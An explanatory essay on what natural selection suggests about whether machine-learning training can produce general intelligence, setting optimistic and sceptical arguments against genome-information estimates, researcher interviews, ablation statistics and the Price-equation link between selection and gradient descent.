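# Evolution and AI Training: What Natural Selection Shows About Whether Machine Learning Can Produce General Intelligence

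## The comparison and the two opposite conclusions drawn from it

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and perform nearly all the kinds of cognitive task that humans can, at human level or above. Engineers are now trying to produce it by machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Both processes change a system through many small steps, and neither starts from a plan of the finished system. Since the 1970s, people have therefore used natural selection as evidence about what machine learning can achieve. Some argue that if a process without foresight could produce general intelligence, engineers can too. Others argue that natural selection succeeded because of features that AI training doesn't share, such as enormous waste and having no goal set by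 anyone.

### How natural selection works

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which the essay *the selfish machine* lists: individuals vary in their traits, offspring inherit those traits, and the traits affect survival and reproduction. Wherever all three hold, the make-up of the population changes.

In a hypothetical population of beetles living on dark soil, one in a hundred is dark, the rest are pale, and offspring have their parent's colour. Birds spot the pale ones more easily, so a dark beetle leaves on average 11 surviving offspring for every 10 that a pale one leaves. The ratio of dark to pale beetles therefore grows by a tenth each generation. After 49 generations most of the beetles are dark, and after 97 generations 99% are, although no beetle changed colour. The dark variant came from a mutation, a random change in the genes. Most mutations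 have no effect on reproduction or are harmful.

A variant's fitness is its reproductive success relative to others in the same environment. The dark beetles' fitness is 1.1 times that of the pale ones on this soil, but it would probably be lower than theirs on pale sand. These values result from the soil, the birds and the beetles without anyone choosing them, and they change when the soil, birds or beetles change. This is why the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in *The Evolution of Life on the Earth*, called natural selection "a principle of local adaptation, not of general advance or progress". Biologists often picture all possible designs as a fitness landscape, in which height stands for fitness and neighbouring points differ by one mutation. Selection tends to move a population uphill, and can strand it on a low hill when a higher one lies across a valley of lower fitness.

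### How training changes a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. Training it requires a loss function, which turns the network's performance into a single number, such as the error in predicting the next word of a text, where lower is better. A loss function is a type of objective function, which the thesis *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) defines as a mapping from a model's state and parameters to a real number that indicates how well the model performs.

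The simplest example has one parameter, w, and one piece of data: for the input 2, the right output is 6. The network multiplies its input by w, and the loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)². At w = 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. Here it is 8w − 24, which is −16 at w = 1. Because the gradient is negative, raising w slightly will lower the loss. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small step size, here 0.05, and moves w by that amount in the direction that lowers the loss. In three steps, w goes from 1 to 1.8, 2.28 and 2.57, while the loss falls from 16 to 5.76, 2.07 and 0.75. Further steps bring w closer to 3, where the loss is zero. A large language model has billions of parameters or more, but a single pass of calculation gives the gradient for all of them, so every step adjusts them all together.

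*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes what evolution and AI training have in common. Each has an inner algorithm that acts (a brain, or a network that plays a video game) and an outer process that edits the inner one over time. The essay then argues against the analogy.

Programmers can also imitate selection directly. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. Programmers call the score "fitness", but they define it themselves, whereas nobody defined fitness for the beetles.

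### The optimistic argument

Hans Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, compared artificial intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and he argued that intelligent animals likewise show that thinking machines are possible. He also argued that biology and technology face the same constraint on search. The number of trials needed to find the best assembly of parts by trying combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts, so both have to work in stages, building small units and then combining them. Evolution went from amino acids to proteins to cells to organs to animals. Moravec concluded that if evolution found something, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". He thought engineers in 1976 lacked the computing power,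 and compared their position to trying to fly with a weak engine. He estimated that the computers of the day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match nervous systems at what nervous systems do best.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did so, then humans can produce AI before long.
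3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system with at least human-level intelligence, and "before long" means within centuries. Defeaters are events, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machine, that would stop people from using an ability they have. The reasoning behind the second premise is that evolution worked without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should be able to produce intelligence much faster.

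Chalmers lists several ways to resist the argument. Perhaps evolution had supernatural or other non-mechanical help, a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. To sharpen the dispute, he adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so anyone who believes in intervention or extraordinary luck must now deny the first. He does not say the same of a complex history, which could be entirely mechanical. Someone who thinks it was can accept the first premise and still reject the second, which is roughly where the sceptical argument starts.

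Chalmers also does not commit to one method, and names brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning as candidates. In 2010 he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, whereas Moravec had thought it was inadequate hardware.

Two versions of the argument emerge once the route matters. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, call the first the argument from problem difficulty:

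1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building a machine of human-level intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.
5. Therefore engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before too long.

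Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth. Their analysis focuses on the premises in between. "Non-hard" describes a world in which a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence. At the other extreme, they imagine a world where workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever evolves one. The fact that humans evolved may not be enough to show which of these worlds we live in, because in both, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where evolution produced intelligence (an observation selection effect).

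Inferring that engineers can succeed because evolution did requires some independent reason to trust human ingenuity. But if we trust it too much, the argument becomes pointless, since sufficiently ingenious engineers would succeed whether or not the problem was easy for evolution. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, offer a more modest version of the inference, in which evolution's success puts an upper bound on the problem's difficulty. Evolution works through random mutation in large populations over many generations. Humans have less time and fewer resources, but they can use theory, planning and foresight, and they have achieved supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are relatively hard for evolution to create. If intelligent search is much faster than evolution, the difficulty for humans should be well below the bound,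 though the speed-up may vary between problems.

The second version is the argument from evolutionary algorithms. It keeps the claims that evolution produced human intelligence and that doing so was non-hard, and then continues differently:

3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to run genetic algorithms that recreate, on a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection performed in the relevant part of the human past.
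4. Therefore, before long, genetic algorithms will be able to produce results comparable to some of evolution's, including human-level intelligence.

This version of the argument depends on hardware rather than insight. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simply rerunning evolution would be far out of reach even after another century of improving chips, so they make the argument depend on how much of evolution's work a programmer could skip. They expect the savings to be large because evolution used much of its selection power on contests between parasites and immune systems, kept producing mutations that were reliably lethal, and did not select only for intelligence. Most present-day AI training uses gradient descent instead of genetic algorithms, so this version applies to it only if gradient descent is at least as good a search method.

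### The sceptical argument

The sceptical argument has no single author. In the form below it is a reconstruction, and its parts come from people who wrote for different purposes, some of whom would reject the conclusion:

1. Evolution produced general intelligence.
2. It did so by exploring broadly and wastefully, through environmental cataclysms, under a fitness that nobody designed.
3. A process without these features cannot produce general intelligence.
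4. AI training lacks them: it searches narrowly and aims at a target that its designers define.
5. Therefore AI training cannot produce general intelligence.

Both sides agree that evolution was wasteful, and much of their disagreement is about whether an engineer could succeed without the waste. Shulman and Bostrom describe the inefficiencies in detail and treat them as avoidable by an engineer. The sceptic thinks some of the apparent waste was necessary, so an engineer who removed it would also remove what made evolution succeed.

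Gould held that humans were the outcome of thousands of linked events, any of which could have gone otherwise. One of his four examples is a cataclysm, the impact of the body that struck the Earth 65 million years ago. Without it, he wrote, dinosaurs would still be dominant and mammals insignificant. In an interview on the page *Stephen Jay Gould*, published by PBS, he added that mammals had competed against dinosaurs for 100 million years without displacing them. Gould drew no lesson for AI training from the impact. He claimed that intelligence was an accident, which is a reason to doubt that it was "non-hard" for evolution. A different claim, that catastrophes are a necessary ingredient, would be a reason to doubt that engineers can produce intelligence without them.

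Several authors have criticized the use of a defined target. *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence* (2024) argues that any restriction outsiders place on variation and selection can make the resulting adaptations less successful. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* makes the practical objection that the objective for a general-purpose system is often unclear or too broad to write down, and that even "do not fall over" is hard to define for a walking robot.

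*AI-GAs* (2019) adds that even if someone had a score for general intelligence, it would be sparse and deceptive. Most candidates would get no signal from it, and following improvements in the score could lead to a dead end. An IQ test, for example, couldn't guide a search that starts from bacteria, because no candidate would score on it until one had roughly the mind of a child. The paper proposes a different route, so its criticism applies only to one way of pursuing general AI.

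Oisin Deery's *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines* comes closest to the argument as a whole. Deery holds that survival needs shape a species' intelligence more fundamentally than anything else does. Because artificial systems have no such needs, their designers must supply an equivalent, which Deery thinks they cannot do. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), Johannes Jaeger bases a related view on the nature of organisms, arguing that living things can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, which algorithms do not do.

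### Three strengths of "cannot"

The "cannot" in the sceptical conclusion can mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

The strongest claim is that machine learning cannot in principle produce general intelligence, whatever the data, time and hardware. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) make a claim of this kind in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. They argue that nobody can list in advance all the uses an organism might make of an object, so no algorithm can deal with those uses, and true general intelligence lies outside the algorithmic framework of present AI research. If the argument is correct, it applies to every algorithm, including ones that nobody has written.

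A weaker claim is that general intelligence is infeasible because, even if a method might produce it given unlimited resources, it would need more computation than anyone could ever assemble. Headline writers often blur the distinction between infeasible and impossible. For example, ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible* reports work by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues, whose argument concerns how much computation learning would take.

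The weakest claim is that present methods cannot reach general intelligence and that some new idea is missing. *The AI Race*, whose subtitle calls current neural-network architectures "a poor basis" for general intelligence, is a recent example. The position is nearly as old as Moravec's essay. Unsigned notes from Stanford, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), agreed with Moravec's general optimism but objected that the ideas of the time might not be adequate even with a billion times the processing power.

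Authors do not always say which of these they mean, and a title can be stronger than the argument supports. William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, judges that Landgrebe and Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* shows only a practical impossibility, using current mathematical techniques, and not a logical one. Deery's abstract likewise has "we cannot" in one sentence and "cannot currently" in the next.

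A trained system that reached general intelligence would refute all three claims. If one generation of systems failed to reach it, that would mainly support the weakest claim. The table shows which claims each kind of evidence can test.

| Kind of evidence | Claim it tests in the optimistic argument | Claim it tests in the sceptical argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual and mathematical analysis | What evolution can find, engineers can build | No process without evolution's special features can succeed; general intelligence is impossible in principle for machine learning |
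| Estimates of computation | Computers will be able to match evolution's search | The computation needed is more than anyone can obtain |
| The history of life | Intelligence was non-hard for evolution | Waste, cataclysms and undesigned fitness contributed to intelligence |
| Experiments with evolution | Selection finds complex abilities repeatedly, by small steps | A changing environment or an undefined target makes a difference to what evolves |
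| The record of trained AI systems | Engineers can solve what evolution solved, and faster | Training towards a defined target yields only narrow abilities; present methods fall short |

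## Which part of building an AI corresponds to evolution

The optimistic and sceptical arguments both compare AI training with natural selection, but training is only one stage of building an AI. Before it starts, researchers write code that fixes the network's architecture (how its parts connect) and its learning rule. The training run then sets the parameters. An animal's abilities come from both the genes it inherits, which natural selection shaped, and what it learns during its life. People have matched the stages of building an AI to evolution and lifetime learning in three ways.

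If training corresponds to evolution, a training run has to do all the design work that natural selection did. The computation performed over evolutionary history would then be a natural benchmark for how much computation the run needs. The ingredients that the sceptic says are missing (waste, cataclysms and a fitness that nobody designed) would be missing from the process that has to succeed.

If training corresponds to one lifetime's learning, the engineers who write the code do the work of evolution. Training might then need no more experience than a person gets while growing up, provided the engineers have found a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. A sceptic who accepts this comparison has to argue that engineers can't find one. Pointing out that gradient descent searches narrowly isn't enough, because a child's brain also learns without the mass extinctions that occur in evolution.

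If training does some of the work of both evolution and learning within a lifetime, a network has to get from its data what a child learns and also much of what a newborn already has. We should expect it to need far more data than a child does, even if its learning algorithm is good.

### Engineers in evolution's place

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steve Byrnes breaks the idea that training corresponds to evolution into three claims. The first is that an outer algorithm searches automatically for an inner one. The second is that the outer algorithm does the design work, so the programmers can't explain how the result operates. The third is that the inner algorithm is generally intelligent even with the outer one switched off, just as people can answer a hard question without evolving further. Byrnes thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI)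 could well arrive with two of these claims true, but not with all three. For example, engineers may let an automated search choose the number of layers in a network, but they would still have designed the algorithm.

He prefers a different set of correspondences:

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| Genome | Source code for building and training the network |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training the network |
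| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained network |

Evolution produced the genome, and engineers write the source code, so they take its place.

Byrnes argues partly from history. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't design flying machines by running an automated search over many generations. People also invented and programmed all the well-known learning algorithms. Even for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, people wrote every part of the complicated learning algorithm, except perhaps the values of some settings.

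He also expects the pattern to continue, because automated search works best for algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for a person to write. An image classifier meets both conditions, since it can process thousands of images a second and has to capture what trucks look like from every side. Search is poorly suited to finding learning algorithms. Running one can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and a search would have to do this for every candidate. Learning algorithms also rest on a few simple principles that people can work out, such as gradient descent.

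Byrnes acknowledges that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 can in a sense learn from the text in its input, and that an automated search produced this ability. He sets this case aside because he doubts that this kind of learning is enough for AGI. Researchers call it in-context learning. A model that sees a few examples of a new task in its input can often do the task, although its parameters stay the same. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an interview Dwarkesh Patel published in October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, recalled a paper on how this might work. A network received pairs of numbers lying on a line and learned to predict the next one, using something resembling gradient descent inside the network. So training can find at least simple learning algorithms that nobody wrote, which makes Byrnes's division of labour less clear-cut than his table suggests.

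### How much a genome can specify

Whether a genome resembles source code depends partly on how much information it can hold, which the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) estimated in *A critique of pure learning*. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four chemical letters and carries at most 2 bits, so the genome can hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections (synapses) each, or 10¹⁴ in total. Identifying the target of each connection takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so a full list of connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, without recording their strengths. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold (Zador rounds this up to six orders of magnitude), even if every nucleotide only specified wiring.

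The list is much shorter for small nervous systems. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so the same method gives about 58,000 bits. Individuals of an inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

In mammals, then, natural selection can't have settled the connections one by one. It could instead select rules for growing a brain, including rules for how experience changes the connections. A short rule can specify a large network. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" wires up a grid of any size. Zador also gives the example of an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, which takes one line to state but an enormous amount of computation to carry out.

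Erden and Faltings (2025) make a similar point from developmental biology in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*. The genome encodes processes that cells carry out as the body grows, not a blueprint of the finished animal. In one experiment, researchers altered the pathways that regulate eye development in fruit flies, and fairly complete eye-like structures grew on the wings. A small genetic change was enough to start eye development in a new place because the program for building an eye already existed.

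A trained network is much larger than a genome. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly the size of a thousand human genomes. The code that defines and trains such a model is tiny by comparison. In this respect Byrnes's table looks right, since the genome, like the code, is a compact description of something much larger. But we can't tell from these sizes how much of an adult's ability comes from the genome and how much from experience.

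### What a newborn already has

Zador thinks most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch, and colts walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

He explains this with two imaginary species that end up equally capable. One has 98% of its adult performance at birth, and the other has 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. The first outcompetes the second because more of its young survive that month and its generations are shorter. Learning is an advantage when the environment changes faster than genes can adapt. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit is. Even then, inherited structure supports the learning. Young rats have neurons that become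 active in particular places the first time they explore outside the nest, although the surroundings determine which place each neuron responds to.

On this view, evolution found a brain prepared to learn certain things quickly, which is some way short of a general-purpose learner. Zador suspects that the genome's small capacity even helped, by favouring wiring rules general enough to work in many parts of the brain. A bigger genome was apparently possible, since the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times the size of ours.

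A network that starts from random parameters inherits no such preparation, except what its architecture supplies. Zador therefore concludes that training has to do the work of both evolution and lifetime learning. He suggests that "supervised learning", the usual term for training on examples labeled with the right answers, could about as accurately be called "supervised evolution". One system that answers questions about images learned from more than 10⁷ such examples. A child asking a question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to get as many.

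This is the best case for the mixed mapping, but Zador's evidence is strongest for animals that learn little. He calls humans an outlier because of our long childhood, and general intelligence includes many abilities that nobody has at birth. He also argued that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities. In 2019 he ranked neural networks below a four-year-old in language and reasoning. They have since improved greatly at both without becoming much more brain-like.

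Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, treat evolution, brains and artificial networks as cases of one kind of process, which they call direct fit. The process repeatedly adjusts a system until its behaviour suits its environment, without working out the environment's rules. They think the brain has ample capacity for this, because a cubic millimetre of cortex contains about 50,000 neurons with some 6,000 adjustable synapses each, or about 300 million adjustable values.

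A system fitted in this way generalises by interpolation, which means it handles new cases that fall within the range of those it has already seen. A face-recognition network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people could identify people who weren't in the training set. Hasson and his co-authors expect that the same network would do worse on East Asian faces if it had been trained only on Western ones. If they are right, the variety of the training data matters more than whether training corresponds to evolution or to childhood. Their account also lets sceptics test whether networks fail on problems outside the range of their data. But "fitting" is a broad term that covers both natural selection, which alters a few hundred megabytes of growth rules over generations, and gradient descent, which adjusts the whole network at every step.

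### What evolution could not keep

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that this difference makes evolution a poor guide to AI. He was responding to people who expect AI abilities to leap suddenly at some point in training, as human abilities did once our ancestors had culture. Pope attributes the human leap to a peculiarity of evolution. What animals learn over their lifetimes is lost when they die, and each generation passes on only a slight change in which genes are common.

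To show how large the loss is, he assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Each person then makes about 1.2 billion updates for every one that evolution makes. Culture let people pass on some of what they learned. If even one ten-thousandth of it reached the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. The figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows what counts as one update in a brain or how it compares with a generation of selection.

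Gradient descent has no such leak, because each step starts from the parameters the previous step left. Developers also divide their computation very differently from evolution. To copy evolution, they would have to train a network for billions of steps, use the outcome to make one small change to the design, delete the network and start again. Instead, they do trial runs on small models and then put most of the computation into one large run. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Some researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop, and one such method spent 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner loop. Later work removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

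Pope concludes that evolution provides no evidence about how fast AI will progress. His argument also weakens the sceptical claim that evolution's waste was necessary. Much of that waste came from discarding what animals had learned, and it's hard to see what an engineer would lose by keeping it.

Gradient descent doesn't replicate evolution's trials of different body plans and brain designs. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that selection among our ancestors could add only a handful of bits to the genome per generation, while gradient descent can absorb far more from each batch of text. A footnote adds that selection can also try out different ways of building an organism, whereas gradient descent fills in the numbers in a fixed structure. Erden and Faltings similarly argue that gradient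 descent amplifies useful patterns among the random starting values but can't add new variation later without disturbing what the network has learned. Someone still has to search for better structures, and engineers currently do most of that.

In the October interview, Patel put Pope's argument to Karpathy, adding that new models can learn from old ones and from the same body of text. Karpathy only half agreed. He thought language models still had no real culture of their own, and asked why one model couldn't write a book for other models to read.

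### How researchers described pretraining in 2025

Most of what a large language model knows comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. Karpathy called this "crappy evolution". A zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution built the ability in. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution, he said, but imitating internet documents is a practical way to reach a similar starting point, from which a model can then learn by trial and error. He expected the result to be a different kind of intelligence, more like a ghost than an animal.

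Patel objected that evolution gives us an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy conceded that the point was subtle, but answered that pretraining does both, because the model picks up facts and also develops internal procedures, such as those behind in-context learning. He suspected that the facts get in the way, and wanted researchers to learn how to remove many of them while keeping the procedures, which he called the "cognitive core". If that worked, it would be good evidence that training can find the kind of learning algorithm that evolution found.

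Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, was more doubtful when he spoke to Patel for *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* in November 2025. He didn't think pretraining had a human counterpart. He said it "tries to play the role of both" evolution and childhood, but a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and understands what they know more deeply. He also thought evolution might have supplied something that pretraining doesn't, and described a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions give people a built-in sense of how well things are going, which they need to act effectively.

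He then suggested a way to distinguish inherited knowledge from a good learning algorithm. Our ancestors needed vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people may learn such skills quickly because evolution prepared them to. Mathematics and programming are far too recent for that. If people also learn these quickly and reliably, they probably have a better general method of learning. That would limit how far Zador's argument applies to human intelligence, and it would make the engineers' task look more like finding an algorithm than recreating a long list of instincts. The inference is uncertain, because mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as judging quantities and distances.

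Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), rejected the comparison between pretraining and animal learning altogether. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, that animals never receive examples of the correct action, but try things and see what happens. Patel replied that people in the Arctic can't work out from scratch how to hunt seals and have to imitate their elders. Sutton accepted this, but regarded such imitation as a small addition to what humans share with other animals. He said that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

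He nevertheless gave engineers much the same role as Byrnes does. In his view, gradient descent finds a solution to the problems it is given, but nothing in it favours solutions that also work elsewhere. Networks that generalise well do so because researchers kept adjusting the design until they did. Sutton also saw an advantage over biology that fits Pope's argument, since a digital mind could learn once and be copied, while every child has to learn about the world anew. He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, a milder verdict than "dead end".

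### Whether the history of AI designs looks like evolution

If engineers have taken evolution's place, the history of their designs might show some of the same patterns. In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026) looked for these patterns in 935 ablation experiments from 161 publications. In an ablation, researchers remove or change one component of a network and measure the effect on performance, much as geneticists disable a gene. The main analysis covers the 568 cases in which researchers removed a component completely. Performance got worse in 68%, stayed about the same in 19% and improved in 13%. In the organisms Spiro used for comparison, 1–6% of mutations are beneficial.

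The distribution of effects, with many small ones and a few very harmful ones, was most like those of fruit flies and yeast. Spiro also counted 125 named architectures from 2012 to 2024. Their cumulative number follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at about 142, with bursts of new designs in 2017 and 2021. Fourteen features each had three to five separate inventors, which Spiro compares with convergent evolution, the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages. He argues that the landscape of possible designs produces these patterns whatever the search method, and that the higher share of improvements measures the advantage of searching with foresight.

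The summary figures overstate the evidence for a match. Spiro had measurements of individual mutations for only two of the organisms. For the others, including flies and yeast, he generated artificial samples from published summaries. The 13% also depends on how he collected the data. None of the 140 experiments gathered by hand showed an improvement, compared with 15% of the 795 that a language model extracted. Spiro says this is because the hand-gathered set contains only removals, but the 13% is also a figure for removals. The number describing the shape of the distribution of harmful effects is 0.65, which is above the biological range of 0.2 to 0.6 that it is said to fall within. Because AI researchers read each other's papers, Spiro treats his counts of independent inventions as upper limits.

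Spiro also considers whether any machine made of many parts would give similar results. Tests in which programmers deliberately damage ordinary software do produce a lopsided distribution with a few very large effects. He answers that modularity alone wouldn't also explain the S-shaped growth and the repeated inventions.

The study covers designs that people chose over a decade, not what happens during a training run, so even a perfect match wouldn't show that training does part of what evolution did. The study fits better with Byrnes's view that engineers stand in for evolution. But if Spiro is right that the landscape produces the same statistics under any search method, the statistics can't show that engineers search the way evolution did, or that they will find what it found.

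## The mathematics of natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection and gradient descent are rules for changing numbers step by step. Selection changes the average traits of a population, and gradient descent changes the parameters of a network. We can therefore compare them mathematically without first deciding which stage of building an AI corresponds to evolution. The sceptical argument works only if the comparison shows that selection can find something that training can't.

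### The Price equation

The population geneticist George Price split any change in a population's average into two parts. Suppose variant i makes up a fraction qᵢ of the population and has the trait value θᵢ, so the average trait is the sum of all the qᵢθᵢ. One generation later, the fraction is qᵢ′ and the variant's own trait value may have shifted by Δθᵢ. Subtracting the old average from the new one gives

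Δθ̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)θᵢ + Σqᵢ′Δθᵢ

The first sum is the change that occurs because some variants become more common. The second is the change that occurs because offspring differ from their parents. Now let wᵢ be the variant's relative fitness, the factor by which its share of the population grows, so that qᵢ′ = wᵢqᵢ and the average of w is 1. The first sum becomes Σqᵢ(wᵢ − 1)θᵢ, which is the covariance of fitness and the trait: a number that is positive when variants with high trait values tend to reproduce more. The second becomes the average of wᵢΔθᵢ. The result is the Price equation:

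Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

For the beetles on dark soil, let θ be 1 for a dark beetle and 0 for a pale one, so that the average of θ is the share of dark beetles. Suppose that half are dark and that dark beetles leave 1.1 times as many offspring as pale ones. Relative to the population's average, the fitness of dark beetles is then 1.048 and that of pale ones is 0.952. The covariance between relative fitness and θ is 0.024, so the dark share rises from 50% to 52.4%. If mutation also made one in a thousand of the dark beetles' offspring pale, the second term would be −0.0005.

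### Frank's law

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, uses this equation to derive one that also covers machine learning. He fits a straight line to fitness against the trait. The covariance then equals the line's slope times the trait's variance. In the half-dark population, the slope is 0.095 and the variance 0.25, which gives 0.024 again. When only 1% of the beetles are dark, their advantage is unchanged and the slope is about the same, but the variance is only 0.0099. Selection has less variation to act on, so the dark share rises by only a tenth of a percentage point.

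With many traits, the slopes form a list f, and the variances and covariances form a table M. Frank calls the second Price term the bias, b, and adds a noise term, ξ, which averages zero:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

To apply this to a single network, Frank imagines the variants clustering ever more tightly around their average. The fitted slope then becomes an ordinary gradient. The variance shrinks to zero, so it can no longer serve as M, and plain gradient descent uses the step size instead. In the one-parameter network described earlier, the gradient of the loss at w = 1 was −16 and the step size was 0.05. Frank uses the gradient of performance rather than loss, which reverses the sign, so f is 16, M is 0.05, and the parameter increases by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8.

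| Term | In a population | In a training run |
|---|---|---|
| f (force) | How steeply fitness rises with each trait | The gradient of the loss, with its sign reversed |
| M (metric) | How much the traits vary, alone and together | The step size; the popular method Adam gives each parameter its own, smaller where recent gradients were large |
| b (bias) | Differences between parents and offspring, such as mutation that tends in one direction | Momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps, or a steady pull of all parameters towards zero |
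| ξ (noise) | Luck in who survives and reproduces | Error from estimating the gradient on a small random batch of data |

Engineers choose M in gradient descent, but in evolution it depends on the variation a population happens to have. Strong selection uses up variation in the direction it favours, which slows the response to selection until mutation restores that variation. If the animals in a population don't vary in some useful direction, M is zero in that direction and the population can't move that way, however steep the slope.

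After deriving the law, Frank calls it "simply a notational partition of change". The derivation assumes nothing about which variants exist or why some do better. The equation therefore fits a lineage going extinct as well as one evolving a larger brain, and a network that learns nothing as well as one that learns to translate. Frank also shows that no other change of the same size (by a suitable measure of distance) would raise fitness more than the one selection makes. But a series of such steps can still end at a low fitness peak. To predict where either process will end up, we would need to know f and M at every later step, and these depend on the landscape. The shared equation is not evidence that training will succeed where selection did.

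### When random mutation follows the gradient

A stronger connection exists for one simple kind of artificial evolution. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analyse the following procedure:

1. Start with a network whose parameters are x, and calculate its loss U(x).
2. Mutate every parameter by adding an independent random number, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
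3. If the loss has not risen, keep the mutation. If it has risen by ΔU, keep the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise restore the old parameters.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The number β sets how strict the procedure is. When β is small, many harmful mutations survive, and when it is infinite, none do. For finite β and very small mutations, each parameter changes according to

dxᵢ/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∂U/∂xᵢ + noise

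This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2 plus random noise, although nothing calculates the gradient. A mutation that points partly downhill is more likely to survive than the opposite mutation, while sideways movements are equally likely in either direction and cancel out on average. With infinite β, the direction is the same, but the average speed is σ/√(2π) however steep the slope.

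Whitelam and his co-authors tested this on networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with 90 parameters, the average of 1,000 runs of mutation closely followed gradient descent. For one with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs was nearly the same network that gradient descent produced. Single runs varied around the average, and at one finite value of β they bore little resemblance to gradient descent. When the mutations were too large, the process no longer matched gradient descent, though the network could still learn with moderately large ones.

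So random variation and selection don't by themselves reach solutions that gradient descent can't. But the result covers only a single network with a fixed structure and a fixed loss function. It doesn't cover competing populations, recombination (in which offspring mix the genes of two parents) or mutations that add new parts to a network. Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated schemes like these don't reduce to simple gradient descent. Biological evolution uses all three, so a sceptic can still hold that its special power comes from them.

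### The price of going without gradients

The correspondence also covers only the path, not how much computation it takes to follow it. Mutation could keep up in the sine-wave tests because gradient descent took extremely small steps, much smaller than an engineer would normally use.

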